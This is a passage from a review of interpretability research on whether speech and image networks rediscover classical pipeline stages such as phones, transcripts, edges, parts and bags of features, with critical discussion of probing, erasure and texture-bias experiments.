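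A second probe named the word to which each slice belonged, out of 8,217 words. It did badly at the last convolutional layer and peaked at over 90%, at layers 9 and 10 in HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 in wav2vec 2.0. Huo and Dunbar then subtracted what the phoneme predicts about each vector:

remainder = h − ĥ(phoneme)

Here ĥ is what a regression predicts from the phoneme label, roughly the average vector for that phoneme. If the slice comes from the *ay* in "knife", the remainder is how this *ay* differs from the average one. At the layers where word accuracy peaked, the phoneme probe now got only 27% to 28% of slices right, but the pattern for words hardly changed.

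Next, they subtracted the average for each triphone, a phoneme together with its two neighbours. This substantially lowered accuracy for words of three to six phonemes, but accuracy stayed well above the 50.3% expected from guessing the most common word for each triphone. A triphone lasts around 200 milliseconds, about as long as a short syllable, so syllable-sized patterns don't fully explain how these layers identify words either.

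The result is good evidence that the middle and upper layers integrate sound over a whole word. Huo and Dunbar are cautious about concluding that the network also represents words separately from their sounds. They removed sequences of at most three phonemes, and a network could identify a long word from a longer sequence without such a representation. They also did not feed the altered vectors back into the network, so the experiment shows what a layer contains but not what later layers use.

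### Variants of a phone, and causal tests

English speakers pronounce the phoneme *t* with a puff of air in "tap", without one in "stop", as a quick tap of the tongue in American "butter", and often as a catch in the throat in "kitten". Classical recognisers had separate models for such variants, called allophones. *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) also models variation within phonemes, representing each phoneme as several subclusters of a self-supervised network's vectors to assess the pronunciation of non-native speakers and people with speech disorders. The method builds in these subclusters, so they don't establish that the network itself sorts sounds into allophones.

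*Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) cites work from the same year claiming that arithmetic works on self-supervised speech networks' representations of sounds, so that [b] = [d] − [t] + [p]. [d] differs from [t] mainly in that the vocal cords vibrate, and adding that difference to [p] should give [b]. If this holds widely, such networks represent phones as combinations of features, more like a phonetician's chart than a recogniser's flat list of phones.

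*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) describes a causal test of whether a network uses the phoneme information that researchers can read from it. The network takes a word as a sequence of phonemes and repeats it. The researchers edit the encoder's internal state so that it should represent the same word with one phoneme replaced, then check whether the frozen decoder produces the altered sequence. They also found that vectors for the same phoneme point in increasingly different directions as its positions in the word move apart, so an edit has to take position into account. But this network is given phonemes from the start, so the test would be more informative about rediscovery if someone ran it on a recogniser that takes audio as input.

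The evidence on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, is about words. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) shows the text obtained from its successive layers. In one English example, a readable transcript appears very late. Layer 30 repeats "They worry me", layer 31 gives the whole passage ending in "Good scheme, Sim!", and layer 32 changes "Sim" to "Sin". The method produces only text, so it can't show whether earlier layers represent phones.

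### Is there a dictionary or a search?

The English pronunciation dictionary that Belinkov, Ali and Glass used to label their data had more than 152,000 words, and the Arabic one more than 950,000. A network that spells letter by letter isn't restricted to such a list, as the spelling "bostin" from Hannun and colleagues' network shows. These networks still spell most words correctly, including many with silent letters, so they must learn a good deal about spelling that the sound alone doesn't supply. This doesn't show whether they store that knowledge word by word or as general patterns.

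Huo and Dunbar found that a probe trained on labelled examples could name the word in over 90% of slices from a layer of HuBERT. They also tried to extract a vocabulary without labels, by cutting the audio where neighbouring vectors differ sharply and sorting the pieces into 13,967 clusters. The score for finding whole words was only about 0.17 out of 1, and two pieces in the same cluster differed on average in about half their phonemes. Removing phoneme information first improved these results only slightly. The layer contains enough information to identify words but does not seem to represent them as a discrete vocabulary.

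Researchers could directly test whether a speech recogniser has learned a pronunciation dictionary by editing its middle layers. For example, they could change the representation of the final *f* sound in "knife" to that of a *t*. If the network then writes "night", it has matched the sounds to a word it has learned, but if it writes "nite", it is probably spelling out the sounds.

There is even less evidence of an explicit search over candidate word sequences. In systems like Deep Speech 2, the network passes over the recording once, and a separate program does any search. The recurrent layers let later sounds affect earlier letters, which gives some of the benefit of a search without a list of candidates. The probes in these studies could not detect such a list because they test for one correct label per slice or segment. A better test would use a recording with noise masking the end of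 "knife" and check whether both "knife" and "night" can be decoded from the network until a later word rules one out.

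## Do speech language models transcribe before they answer?

A speech language model takes a recording, such as a spoken question, and produces an answer. It replaces a two-stage pipeline, called a cascade, in which a recogniser writes a transcript and a text language model answers from the transcript alone. Both stages still exist as working systems, so researchers can give the same recordings to a cascade and a speech language model and compare the answers one by one.

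Most speech language models combine existing parts. An encoder turns the recording into vectors, a small adapter network converts these into vectors similar to those of written words, and a text model processes the result together with a written prompt. Ultravox connects Whisper's encoder to Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2-Audio connects a Whisper encoder to Qwen2 7B.

### The same recordings for both systems

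In a 2026 preprint on cascade equivalence, Jayadev Billa tested whether speech language models do anything that a cascade doesn't. Billa compared each speech model with a cascade that combined Whisper with the speech model's own text model. If the text models differed, the two systems might disagree only because one text model reasons better.

To measure agreement on individual recordings, Billa used Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck:

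κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the two systems give the same answer, and p_e is how often they would do so by chance. Ultravox and its cascade reached an agreement score of 0.93 when sorting news stories by topic. With four equally common topics, p_e is 0.25, so the two gave the same label to about 95% of the stories. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, scoring 0.54 to 0.85 depending on the task. The agreement extended to mistakes, with Billa's score for shared wrong answers reaching 0.96.

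Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared successes that two systems work the same way, because any two systems agree when both are right. But these two systems contain the same text model, which would probably mislabel the same ambiguous story however the words reached it. Their agreement shows that roughly the same words reach the text model in both systems, but not that the speech model produces a transcript along the way.

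Much of the audio was also synthetic, and clean synthetic speech removes most of the transcription errors that would otherwise distinguish a cascade from a speech model. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) found that a cascade's accuracy on facts stated in a recording fell from 100% to 72.3% on natural speech, where its recogniser turned "Monterey" into "Ontario".

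Cascades and end-to-end models lose different amounts of accuracy in noise, but studies disagree about which loses more. When the noise was as loud as the speech, Billa's cascades lost 0.5% to 4.2% of accuracy and the end-to-end models lost 3.9% to 12.7%. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found the reverse for Korean questions. It tested only one speech model, the newer Qwen2.5-Omni, which beat a cascade with a nearly identical text model in every condition and had its largest lead in the heaviest noise.

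Speech models and cascades also make different kinds of errors. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes a speech model that often recovered what a speaker wanted when noise had ruined the cascade's transcript. But when asked for "some rap music", the model identified the right action and replaced "rap" with "rock". A cascade with a correct transcript keeps the exact word.

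### Text in the late layers

Billa then used the logit lens to look for a transcript in each model's layers. Almost none of the words it produced at the audio positions matched the true transcript until about layer 20. In Ultravox, the share that matched rose to 34% at layer 31, the last. In Qwen2-Audio, it peaked at 23% at layer 28. Ultravox's text was closer to a paraphrase than a transcript. Where the speaker said "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the text read "the House of Commons in July".

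To see whether this text was enough to produce the model's answers, Billa gave the words from layer 31 of Ultravox to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B with the same prompt:

| Task | Agreement of Ultravox with the Whisper cascade | Agreement of Ultravox with the copy | Accuracy of the copy | Accuracy of Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.933 | 0.943 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Sentiment | 0.737 | 0.141 | 51.3% | 84.2% |
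| Commonsense questions | 0.800 | 0.253 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| Emotion in TV dialogue | 0.556 | 0.154 | 22.4% | 42.1% |

A few keywords such as "football" or "stocks" identify a topic, so a third of the words can be enough. On sentiment, which has two possible answers, the copy did no better than guessing, while Ultravox was right 84% of the time. Ultravox must therefore have used information that the logit lens did not recover.

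Billa took a match between the copy and Ultravox as a sign that the text causes the answer. That doesn't follow, even for topics, because the experiment shows that the text is enough for another model, and Ultravox could reach the same label from other information. Each layer can also draw only on what the layers below it have produced, so text that becomes readable at the last layer comes too late for the model to reason over. If Ultravox does transcribe before it answers, the transcript must exist earlier, in a form the logit lens can't show.

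Qwen2-Audio looks more like a classical cascade than Ultravox does, because its encoder apparently does much of the speech recognition before the text model begins. A probe recovered about half the characters of the transcript from the first layer of Qwen2-Audio's text model, but only 29% from the last. In Ultravox, the probe recovered 3% from the first layer, rising to 20% in later layers.

### Erasing the text

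For evidence of use, Billa turned to concept erasure, using LEACE to remove 159 directions that predicted the text, at nine layers at once, and compared the damage with that from 159 random directions and from the two directions that predicted loudness and pitch. Ultravox's accuracy was:

| Erased from Ultravox | News topic | Sentiment | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 86.1% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
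| Text (159 directions) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Random (159 directions) | 78.9% | 84.6% | 18.9% | 51.2% |
| Loudness and pitch (2 directions) | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.7% | 53.2% |

Billa concluded that text representations are causally necessary. Qwen2-Audio also fell to 0.0% on every task.

Sentiment and sarcasm are two-way choices, so a model that had only lost the speaker's words would guess and be right about half the time. Ultravox's score of zero after the erasure suggests instead that it stopped giving valid answers. A language model may well use its text-predicting directions to represent any text, including the written question and its own reply. If the erasure also reached the question and reply, it would have stopped the model from reading the question or naming a label, whether or not the model transcribes speech.

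The random control doesn't solve this, because it matches the erased directions in number but not in importance to the model. Importance evidently varies a lot. On news topics, removing two acoustic directions lowered the score by 12.9 points, while removing 159 random ones lowered it by 4.0. A fairer control would remove directions that are as important to the model as the erased ones but don't predict the transcript.

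Replacing the text would be even more informative. A researcher could take the vectors from a recording about football, insert the part that encodes text into the vectors from a recording about share prices, and check whether the model answers "sport". The erasures are good evidence that both models depend on directions that encode text, but much weaker evidence that they have a transcription stage.

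### Where the text stage comes from

Even a clear transcription stage in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio would not be a full rediscovery, because their designers built much of the old pipeline into them. Both use Whisper, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech and translate it into English, and a text model that had already learned to answer written questions.

The information passed between the parts reflects their earlier training. In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) matched each vector that a model's adapter passes on to the nearest word, or piece of a word, in the text model's vocabulary. For a French sentence meaning "he died in Osaka on Tuesday", the nearest words included "him", "died" and "Sunday". Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN, another model with a Whisper encoder, often passed on English meanings like these, even for languages that SALMONN's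 speech training had not included. Phi-4-Multimodal, whose encoder had learned only recognition, tended to spell out the sounds with pieces of English words, so that French "mari" became "mixtures", "aris" and "ari". A classical recogniser would have passed on the French words. The matching method could interpret at most half of the words.

Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied models with no built-in speech recogniser. The models receive speech as discrete units from a self-supervised network such as HuBERT and learn only to predict the next unit or word. Some training sentences switch between text and speech units, with "the monkey climbed" as text, the next few words as speech units, and "tree" as text again.

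In one such model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, the logit lens showed mostly speech units in the first layers, mostly text from about layer 2 to 25, and speech units again at the end. For 62% of the spoken words in short factual prompts, the correct word was among the ten most likely words at some layer. The text formed gradually as the sound arrived: "kingdom" first appeared as "king", and "white" as "why". After "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the middle layers also favoured "London", though nobody had said it.

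Sternberg and colleagues then trained versions of the model with different starting points and data:

| Starting point | Training data | Correct word among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Trained text model | Speech, text and one-third mixed sentences | 48.8% |
| Trained text model | Speech, text and five-sixths mixed sentences | 2.7% |
| Trained text model | Speech and text, never mixed | 3.8% |
| Trained text model | Speech only | 0.2% |
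| Random weights | Speech, text and one-third mixed sentences | 2.2% |

This is the best evidence that transcription can emerge in models that were never trained to transcribe and have no parts taken from a speech recogniser. But their knowledge of text came from a trained text model, and training on the mixed sentences, which were built using transcripts, rewarded them for connecting sounds with words. Models that started from random weights also did poorly on factual questions, so their result is weak evidence of what a strong model would do if it learned from speech alone.

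Sternberg and colleagues found that the model did not consistently transcribe a word before predicting the continuation. They ran no interventions. Among their models, those that transcribed better tended to have better factual knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.70), but the researchers caution that this doesn't establish a cause.

### An inner transcript would be a poor one

A speech model that transcribed as accurately as Whisper and kept its text model intact should answer about as well as a cascade, but many speech models do worse. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, compared speech models' answers to spoken questions with the original text models' answers to the same questions in writing. On average over six tests, a Whisper cascade scored 2.2 points below its text model, Qwen2.5-Omni 5.0 and Qwen2-Audio 17.8.

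Qwen2-Audio lost only 2.2 points when it received the questions in writing, so adding speech had done little harm to its text abilities. Most of the loss comes from the way speech reaches the models. Cuervo and colleagues call this problem misalignment, where a model predicts different next words for the same sentence depending on whether it arrives as speech or text. Training the model to copy the text model's predictions reduced this misalignment.

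Speech translation shows a similar shortfall. *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025) joined pretrained speech encoders to language models, but the combined system still performed worse than a cascade on English-to-German translation. Some translation models write a transcript before translating, so the old transcription stage appears in their output. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) found that one such model made almost no use of the speech while translating and relied on the transcript and the words it had already translated. Two changes to its training increased the contribution of the speech, the larger by a factor of 2.2, without harming translation quality.

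### Tone of voice

The main reason to build a speech model instead of a cascade is that a transcript omits how someone speaks. In Billa's experiments, the models kept some of this information. A linear probe explained 86% of the variation in loudness at the first layer of Ultravox's text model and 83% at the last. For pitch, the figures were 37% and 31%. Erasing the loudness and pitch information lowered Ultravox's scores by only 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm. Billa concluded that the models have the information but largely don't use it.

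These tests could hardly have given a different result. Ultravox scored 57.2% on sarcasm before any erasure, and guessing would score 50%, so there was little performance to lose. Qwen2-Audio's emotion score fell by 18 points, but erasing 159 random directions lowered it even more, so the drop is not good evidence that the model uses the voice.

How much information from the audio survives also depends on the cue. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) found that probes identified emotion in Qwen2-Audio about as well at the last layer (87.7%) as in the encoder (86.6%), but their accuracy at identifying the speaker fell from 98.0% to 58.9% on one set of recordings. In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), signs of pain in the voice were easiest to detect in the first blocks of the encoder and faded in later layers, but pain that speakers described in words stayed detectable throughout.

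In most behavioural tests, models rely more on the words than on the voice. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, played models emotionally neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different tones of voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right emotion 34.9% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni 34.0%, where random guessing would give 12.5%. Adding the transcript raised Gemini's accuracy to 41.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's to 19.8%, so the neutral words seem to have overridden what Qwen2.5-Omni had picked up from the voice. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, found that when audio and text contradict each other, models follow the text even when instructed to trust the audio.

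These results show that the models use the voice, but only weakly. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) tested the link between voice and answer directly in four models by patching in, at the point of answering, the internal state from a matched recording in a different tone. In the two most responsive models, this changed the odds of the corresponding answer at least 27-fold. In Phi-4, it less than doubled them. Patching so late in the network may partly transfer an answer the model has already computed, but the results show that information at that stage can affect the output.

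*AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) found that models asked about a property of a sound mostly retrieved it from the audio positions, whereas a strict cascade would have only words to use. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) measured how much a system's decisions changed when it received the recording instead of the transcript. A words-only cascade's decisions barely changed (+0.01). Eleven speech models responded to the voice more than the cascade did, and eight of them also passed a stricter version of the test.

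## Do image networks learn the features that engineers used to design?

Unlike speech engineers, who had phones, vision engineers never settled on a list of units between pixels and objects. By 2010 they had two successful designs that both started from edges but built up to objects in different ways, so a network could rediscover either.

### Two designs that start from edges

The pedestrian detector of Dalal and Triggs divided the image into small cells and added up the brightness changes in each of nine directions within each cell, producing a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which David Lowe introduced in 1999, builds similar histograms, but only around points that stand out from their surroundings. It measures directions relative to the strongest one at that point and describes the neighbourhood in 128 numbers (4 × 4 cells × 8 directions).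 These numbers stay much the same when the camera tilts or comes closer, so a program can match the same street sign in two photographs.

The part model of Felzenszwalb and colleagues built objects from HOG features by matching templates for the parts and subtracting a penalty for each part that was out of place. The other design, the bag of features, ignores where features appear. It groups local features such as SIFT's into a vocabulary of "visual words", counts how often each word occurs in the image and passes the counts to a classifier. Brendel and Bethge (2019) point out in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* that five unconnected wheels would give a simple model of this kind more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle would. Still, the best bag-of-features models had the right answer among their top five guesses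 for up to 75% of images in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### From edges to cars

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, started the move away from hand-made features. Its first five layers are convolutional, meaning that each layer slides small filters over its input and records how well each filter matches at every position. The filters start as random noise, and training shapes them.

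AlexNet's first-layer filters apply directly to pixels, so a researcher can display them as small pictures. Most are either striped patches at various angles and widths, called Gabor filters, or contrasts between two colours. The same two kinds make up most of the first layer in many other image networks, probably because edges describe natural images compactly. These filters are the closest match between learned and hand-designed features, though the match isn't exact, since HOG keeps little information about colour or stripe width. AlexNet's later layers use the filters, because they receive the image only through them.

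Filters in higher layers apply to the outputs of other filters, so displaying them directly reveals little. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus projected a filter's responses back to the pixels to show which structures in an image patch excited it. For the upper layers, these projections often show parts of objects. But the viewer still has to decide what a filter detects.

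Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a measurement. They assembled images in which people or programs had labelled colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel, for a total of 1,197 concepts. They then tested each unit, meaning one filter together with its responses across the image:

1. Run all the images through the network and find the response level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
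2. Mark the regions where the unit exceeds that level.
3. Compare the marked regions with the labelled regions for each concept.

The score is the overlap divided by the total area that the two sets of regions cover:

IoU = (pixels in both) / (pixels in either)

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if this "intersection over union" was above 0.04. Two 1,000-pixel regions reach that threshold if they share 77 pixels. The threshold is this low partly because each unit marks so little of the images. If dogs filled 5% of the pixels, a unit that marked only dogs could score at most 0.1. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

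To check the labels, they showed people the image patches that most excited each unit in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes:

| Layer | Units that people could interpret | Share of those for which the automatic label fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 71% |

Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for parts and objects appeared in the fifth. This is the classical order, partly because of the architecture. A first-layer filter in AlexNet covers 11 × 11 pixels, which is too small to contain a wheel, while a fifth-layer unit covers 163 × 163. The architecture doesn't explain why fifth-layer units respond to objects and not just to large patterns, which evidently depends partly on the training task. Networks trained on scenes developed more object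 detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, and networks trained without human labels developed many texture detectors but few for objects. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are more meaningful than random mixtures of units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 responses of the fifth layer. The rotation loses no information, and the next layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had therefore lined up many concepts with individual units, although nothing in the task required it.

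The method can find only concepts in its collection, which has no category for edges or curves. Another group of researchers spent thousands of hours examining single units in InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014. *Curve Detectors* describes ten units in one of its early layers that respond to curves. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it, and together the ten cover all orientations. Their responses don't depend on brightness, texture or colour. Neither HOG nor SIFT has a feature for curves.

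*Curve Circuits* (2021) explains how the network detects curves. The weights show that a curve unit adds responses to smaller curves and lines that lie along its path and subtracts responses to those that bend the opposite way. The researchers then set the weights of a small artificial network by hand to follow this rule. When they showed it synthetic curves of many sizes and orientations, its units responded much like the originals. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the explanation is specific enough to build similar units from it.

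In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced similar connections in later layers. A circle detector gets its input from curves, a dog-head detector from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car detector from windows, car body and wheels. The car detector's weights depend on position. Windows raise its activation when they are at the top and lower it when they are at the bottom, and wheels do the opposite. This is very close to a part model, except that the network learned the parts and their positions in training.

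In the next layer, however, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that respond mainly to dogs. The researchers also chose which units to trace, so these circuits show that InceptionV1 contains part-based recognition, but not how much of its recognition works this way.

### Rewriting a part model as a network

The similarity between the car circuit and a part model has a mathematical basis. In *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) showed that a convolutional network can carry out every step of a part model's calculation. A part model that detects cars, for example, might have one template for the whole car and others for its parts.

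1. *Match the templates.* The part model compares each template with the features at every position. A convolution does the same thing, so one layer with P + 1 filters produces P + 1 maps of scores.

2. *Let the parts move.* For each part and each position p, the model looks for the best match nearby, minus a penalty that grows with distance:

   D(p) = max over q of [ f(q) − d(p − q) ], with d(r) = ar² + br

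Here f(q) is the part's score at position q, and training sets a and b for each part. Suppose the wheel template scores 2 where the wheel should be and 5 three cells away. With a = 0.2 and b = 0, the distant match scores 5 − 0.2 × 9 = 3.2 after the penalty, which is more than 2, so the model uses it. Ordinary convolutional networks have a similar step, max pooling, which takes the highest value within a fixed window. This is the same formula with a penalty of zero inside the window and infinity outside it.

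3. *Add the parts together.* The model adds the score of the whole-car template to the scores of the parts, reading each part's score at its usual offset from the whole. This is also a convolution. Its filter contains a single 1 for each map, at that part's offset, and zeros elsewhere.

4. *Choose a view.* A part model usually has several versions of an object, such as a car from the side and a car from the front, and keeps the highest score. Networks can do this with a maxout unit, which outputs the largest of its inputs.

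The result proves that a convolutional network *can* compute exactly what a part model computes, but not that a trained network does so. Girshick and colleagues set the ones and zeros in step 3 by hand, and ordinary max pooling has no penalty that grows with distance. They also trained their system in two stages, although they noted that training it end to end was possible. *End-to-End Integration of a Convolutional Network, Deformable Parts Model and Non-Maximum Suppression* (2014) later built the part model into a network as a dedicated layer. Finding parts in such a network would not be evidence of rediscovery, for the same reason that finding vehicles inside UniAD isn't.

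The experiments of Girshick and colleagues bear more directly on what networks learn. They ran part models on two kinds of features, HOG and the fifth layer of an AlexNet-style network that had learned only to classify ImageNet photographs. The score is mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, over 20 kinds of object:

| Features | Parts per view | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | none | 25.2% |
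| HOG | 8 | 33.7% |
| Fifth layer | none | 43.3% |
| Fifth layer | 8 | 44.4% |
| Fifth layer, each response spread to neighbouring cells | none | 45.2% |

Adding parts improved the HOG detector by 8.5 points but the network-based one by only 1.1. A simple spreading step, which lets features move somewhat, did better than explicit parts. Girshick and colleagues suggested that the fifth layer's filters already act as a shared set of parts. The filters they displayed responded to cat heads, human faces and the upper-left quarter of a circle.

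The results fit that explanation, but explicit parts might instead add little to fifth-layer features simply because each feature already covers a large piece of the object, whether or not it represents that piece as a part. A fifth-layer feature covers a patch of 163 × 163 pixels, while a HOG cell describes a tiny piece of the image.

### Recognition without arrangement

Brendel and Bethge tested how far the other classical design could go with learned features. They took ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and replaced many of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, so that no unit could take in more than a small square of the image. The resulting BagNets compute the evidence for each class in every small patch and then average it over the image:

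evidence for a class = average over patches of (w · patch features)

where w is a set of weights for that class. The average is the same wherever the patches are, so a BagNet can't use the arrangement of parts at all.

A BagNet using patches of 17 × 17 pixels from images of 224 × 224 had the right class among its top five predictions 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, it reached 87.6%. Some of the patches it relied on showed parts of objects, such as the beaks of flamingos. Others showed incidental features of the photographs. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers on a greenish background, because anglers hold up the fish for the camera.

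These results show that a network can recognise ImageNet photographs without assembling objects from parts in the right places, but not that ordinary networks work this way. Brendel and Bethge therefore looked for signs of the same strategy in networks without the restriction. They scrambled images to destroy the overall layout while keeping the local features. VGG-16, a 16-layer network from 2014, still got 79.4% right, compared with 90.1% on the intact images, while people found the scrambled images much harder.

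They also tested networks for a property of bag models. If a model only adds up evidence, covering several distant patches at once should reduce the evidence by the sum of the reductions from covering each one alone. VGG-16 came close to this when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated from it more, so they seem to combine information over larger distances.

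Brendel and Bethge concluded that networks had improved on the old bag-of-features systems mostly through better tuning rather than a different way of deciding. Their evidence supports this much better for VGG-16 than for the deeper networks. If they are right, image networks rediscovered a classical pipeline, the bag of features rather than the part model.

### Texture or shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, put shape and surface pattern in direct conflict. They used a program that redraws one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was:

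| | Answers that followed the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the architecture in which Olah and colleagues found the curve and car circuits. A network can evidently contain units that detect shapes and assemble them into objects, and still give the answer that the texture suggests. So being able to decode the stages of the classical hierarchy from a network doesn't show that the network uses them to reach its answer.

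Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures followed the shape 81% of the time. BagNets couldn't make the same change. The version with 9 × 9 patches fell from 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet to 10.0% on the repainted one, so the repainted task does require information from larger areas. ResNet-50 can therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape, and its preference for texture came largely from training on photographs in which texture predicts the class.

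In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith also attributed texture bias mainly to the training images. They found that altering those images, for example by blurring them, affected the bias much more than changing the training objective or the architecture.

In a more recent reply, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) identify three faults in the conflict-image test. The "texture" also carries colour and pieces of outline. It covers the background as well as the object, which gives it extra weight in a network that averages over the image. The human participants chose their answers by clicking on icons that showed object silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

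Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead and measured how much accuracy survived. They cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to destroy the overall shape, used a 6 × 6 grid to destroy local shape as well, smoothed the surface to reduce texture, and converted images to grey. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
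|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. In their view, the older networks have the part-sized shapes from the middle of the classical hierarchy but depend much less on how those shapes fit together.

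However, the columns aren't equally severe tests. By the paper's measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. Networks may seem to need texture less than shape partly because the experiment removed less of the texture. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods only reduce each kind of information and may add artefacts. The comparison between rows is more reliable because each system saw the same altered images. It shows that the basic ResNet-50 was far more fragile than people, and that modern training closed much of the gap.

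Both sides of the dispute assume that networks use properties people have names for. Networks can also classify by patterns that people can't see, and neither kind of experiment would detect those patterns.

### Vision transformers

Convolutional networks are a poor test of whether training alone produces an order from simple to complex, because units in their lower layers take input from too small an area of the image to detect large objects. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Attention lets every patch draw information from every other from the first layer, so the architecture would allow the network to detect whole objects early.

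Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, found that transformers still follow roughly the old order. They examined four vision transformers with the same 12-layer architecture but different training. For each unit, they collected the images that activated it most and used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to choose the best description from 20,000 common English words. In all four networks, colours were the main category of label in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. In one network, 19 first-layer units were labelled "green". Textures were common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late layers.

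Dorszewski and colleagues discarded units whose best word fitted poorly, so the labels cover fewer than half the units. Participants in an earlier user study of the labelling method judged 55–80% of its descriptions to be fitting. The categories used by Dorszewski and colleagues include colours, textures, objects and places, but not edges or object parts. Their study therefore supports a progression from simple to complex but can't show whether the networks go through a stage of parts. *LSA-PAST* (2026), a design for adapting vision transformers to new tasks, treats a fuller version of the hierarchy as established, with colours and edges in layers 1–4, object structure in layers 5–8 and global relations above, although the middle step has the least support.

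*RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) argues that ordinary vision transformers lack an explicit version of that step. Individual patches may carry useful information about a cat's ear, but, according to the paper, nothing in the network groups them into an ear. The paper adds a bottleneck to each layer that forces patches to pass information through a small number of shared vectors. This improved the separation of objects into parts by 12 points over the best existing method on five tests. The improvement suggests that the standard network did not group patches well by itself, but a network could use parts without drawing clean borders around them.

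Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for intermediate stages without choosing the categories beforehand. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, an image network from Meta that learned from photographs without labels. They used the class token, a vector that gathers information about the whole image, and asked whether any feature matched a group in ImageNet's family tree of categories, such as "bird". The measure was

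coverage = (classes that activate the feature) / (all classes in the smallest group that contains them)

At layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to a mix of unrelated ones. The best exception responded to seven kinds of bird, a coverage of 0.119. By layer 36, 90 features covered a whole group perfectly, including whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. These results show that the later layers matched the family tree better, although Olson and colleagues write in their discussion that the early layers did.

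This hierarchy groups objects by kind (an orca is a whale), while the one in the part model divides objects into parts (a wheel is part of a car). Classical detectors had no stage that sorted objects into families. In the early layers, the class token also held almost no information, but the network may still have been processing the image there, because the patches have vectors of their own.

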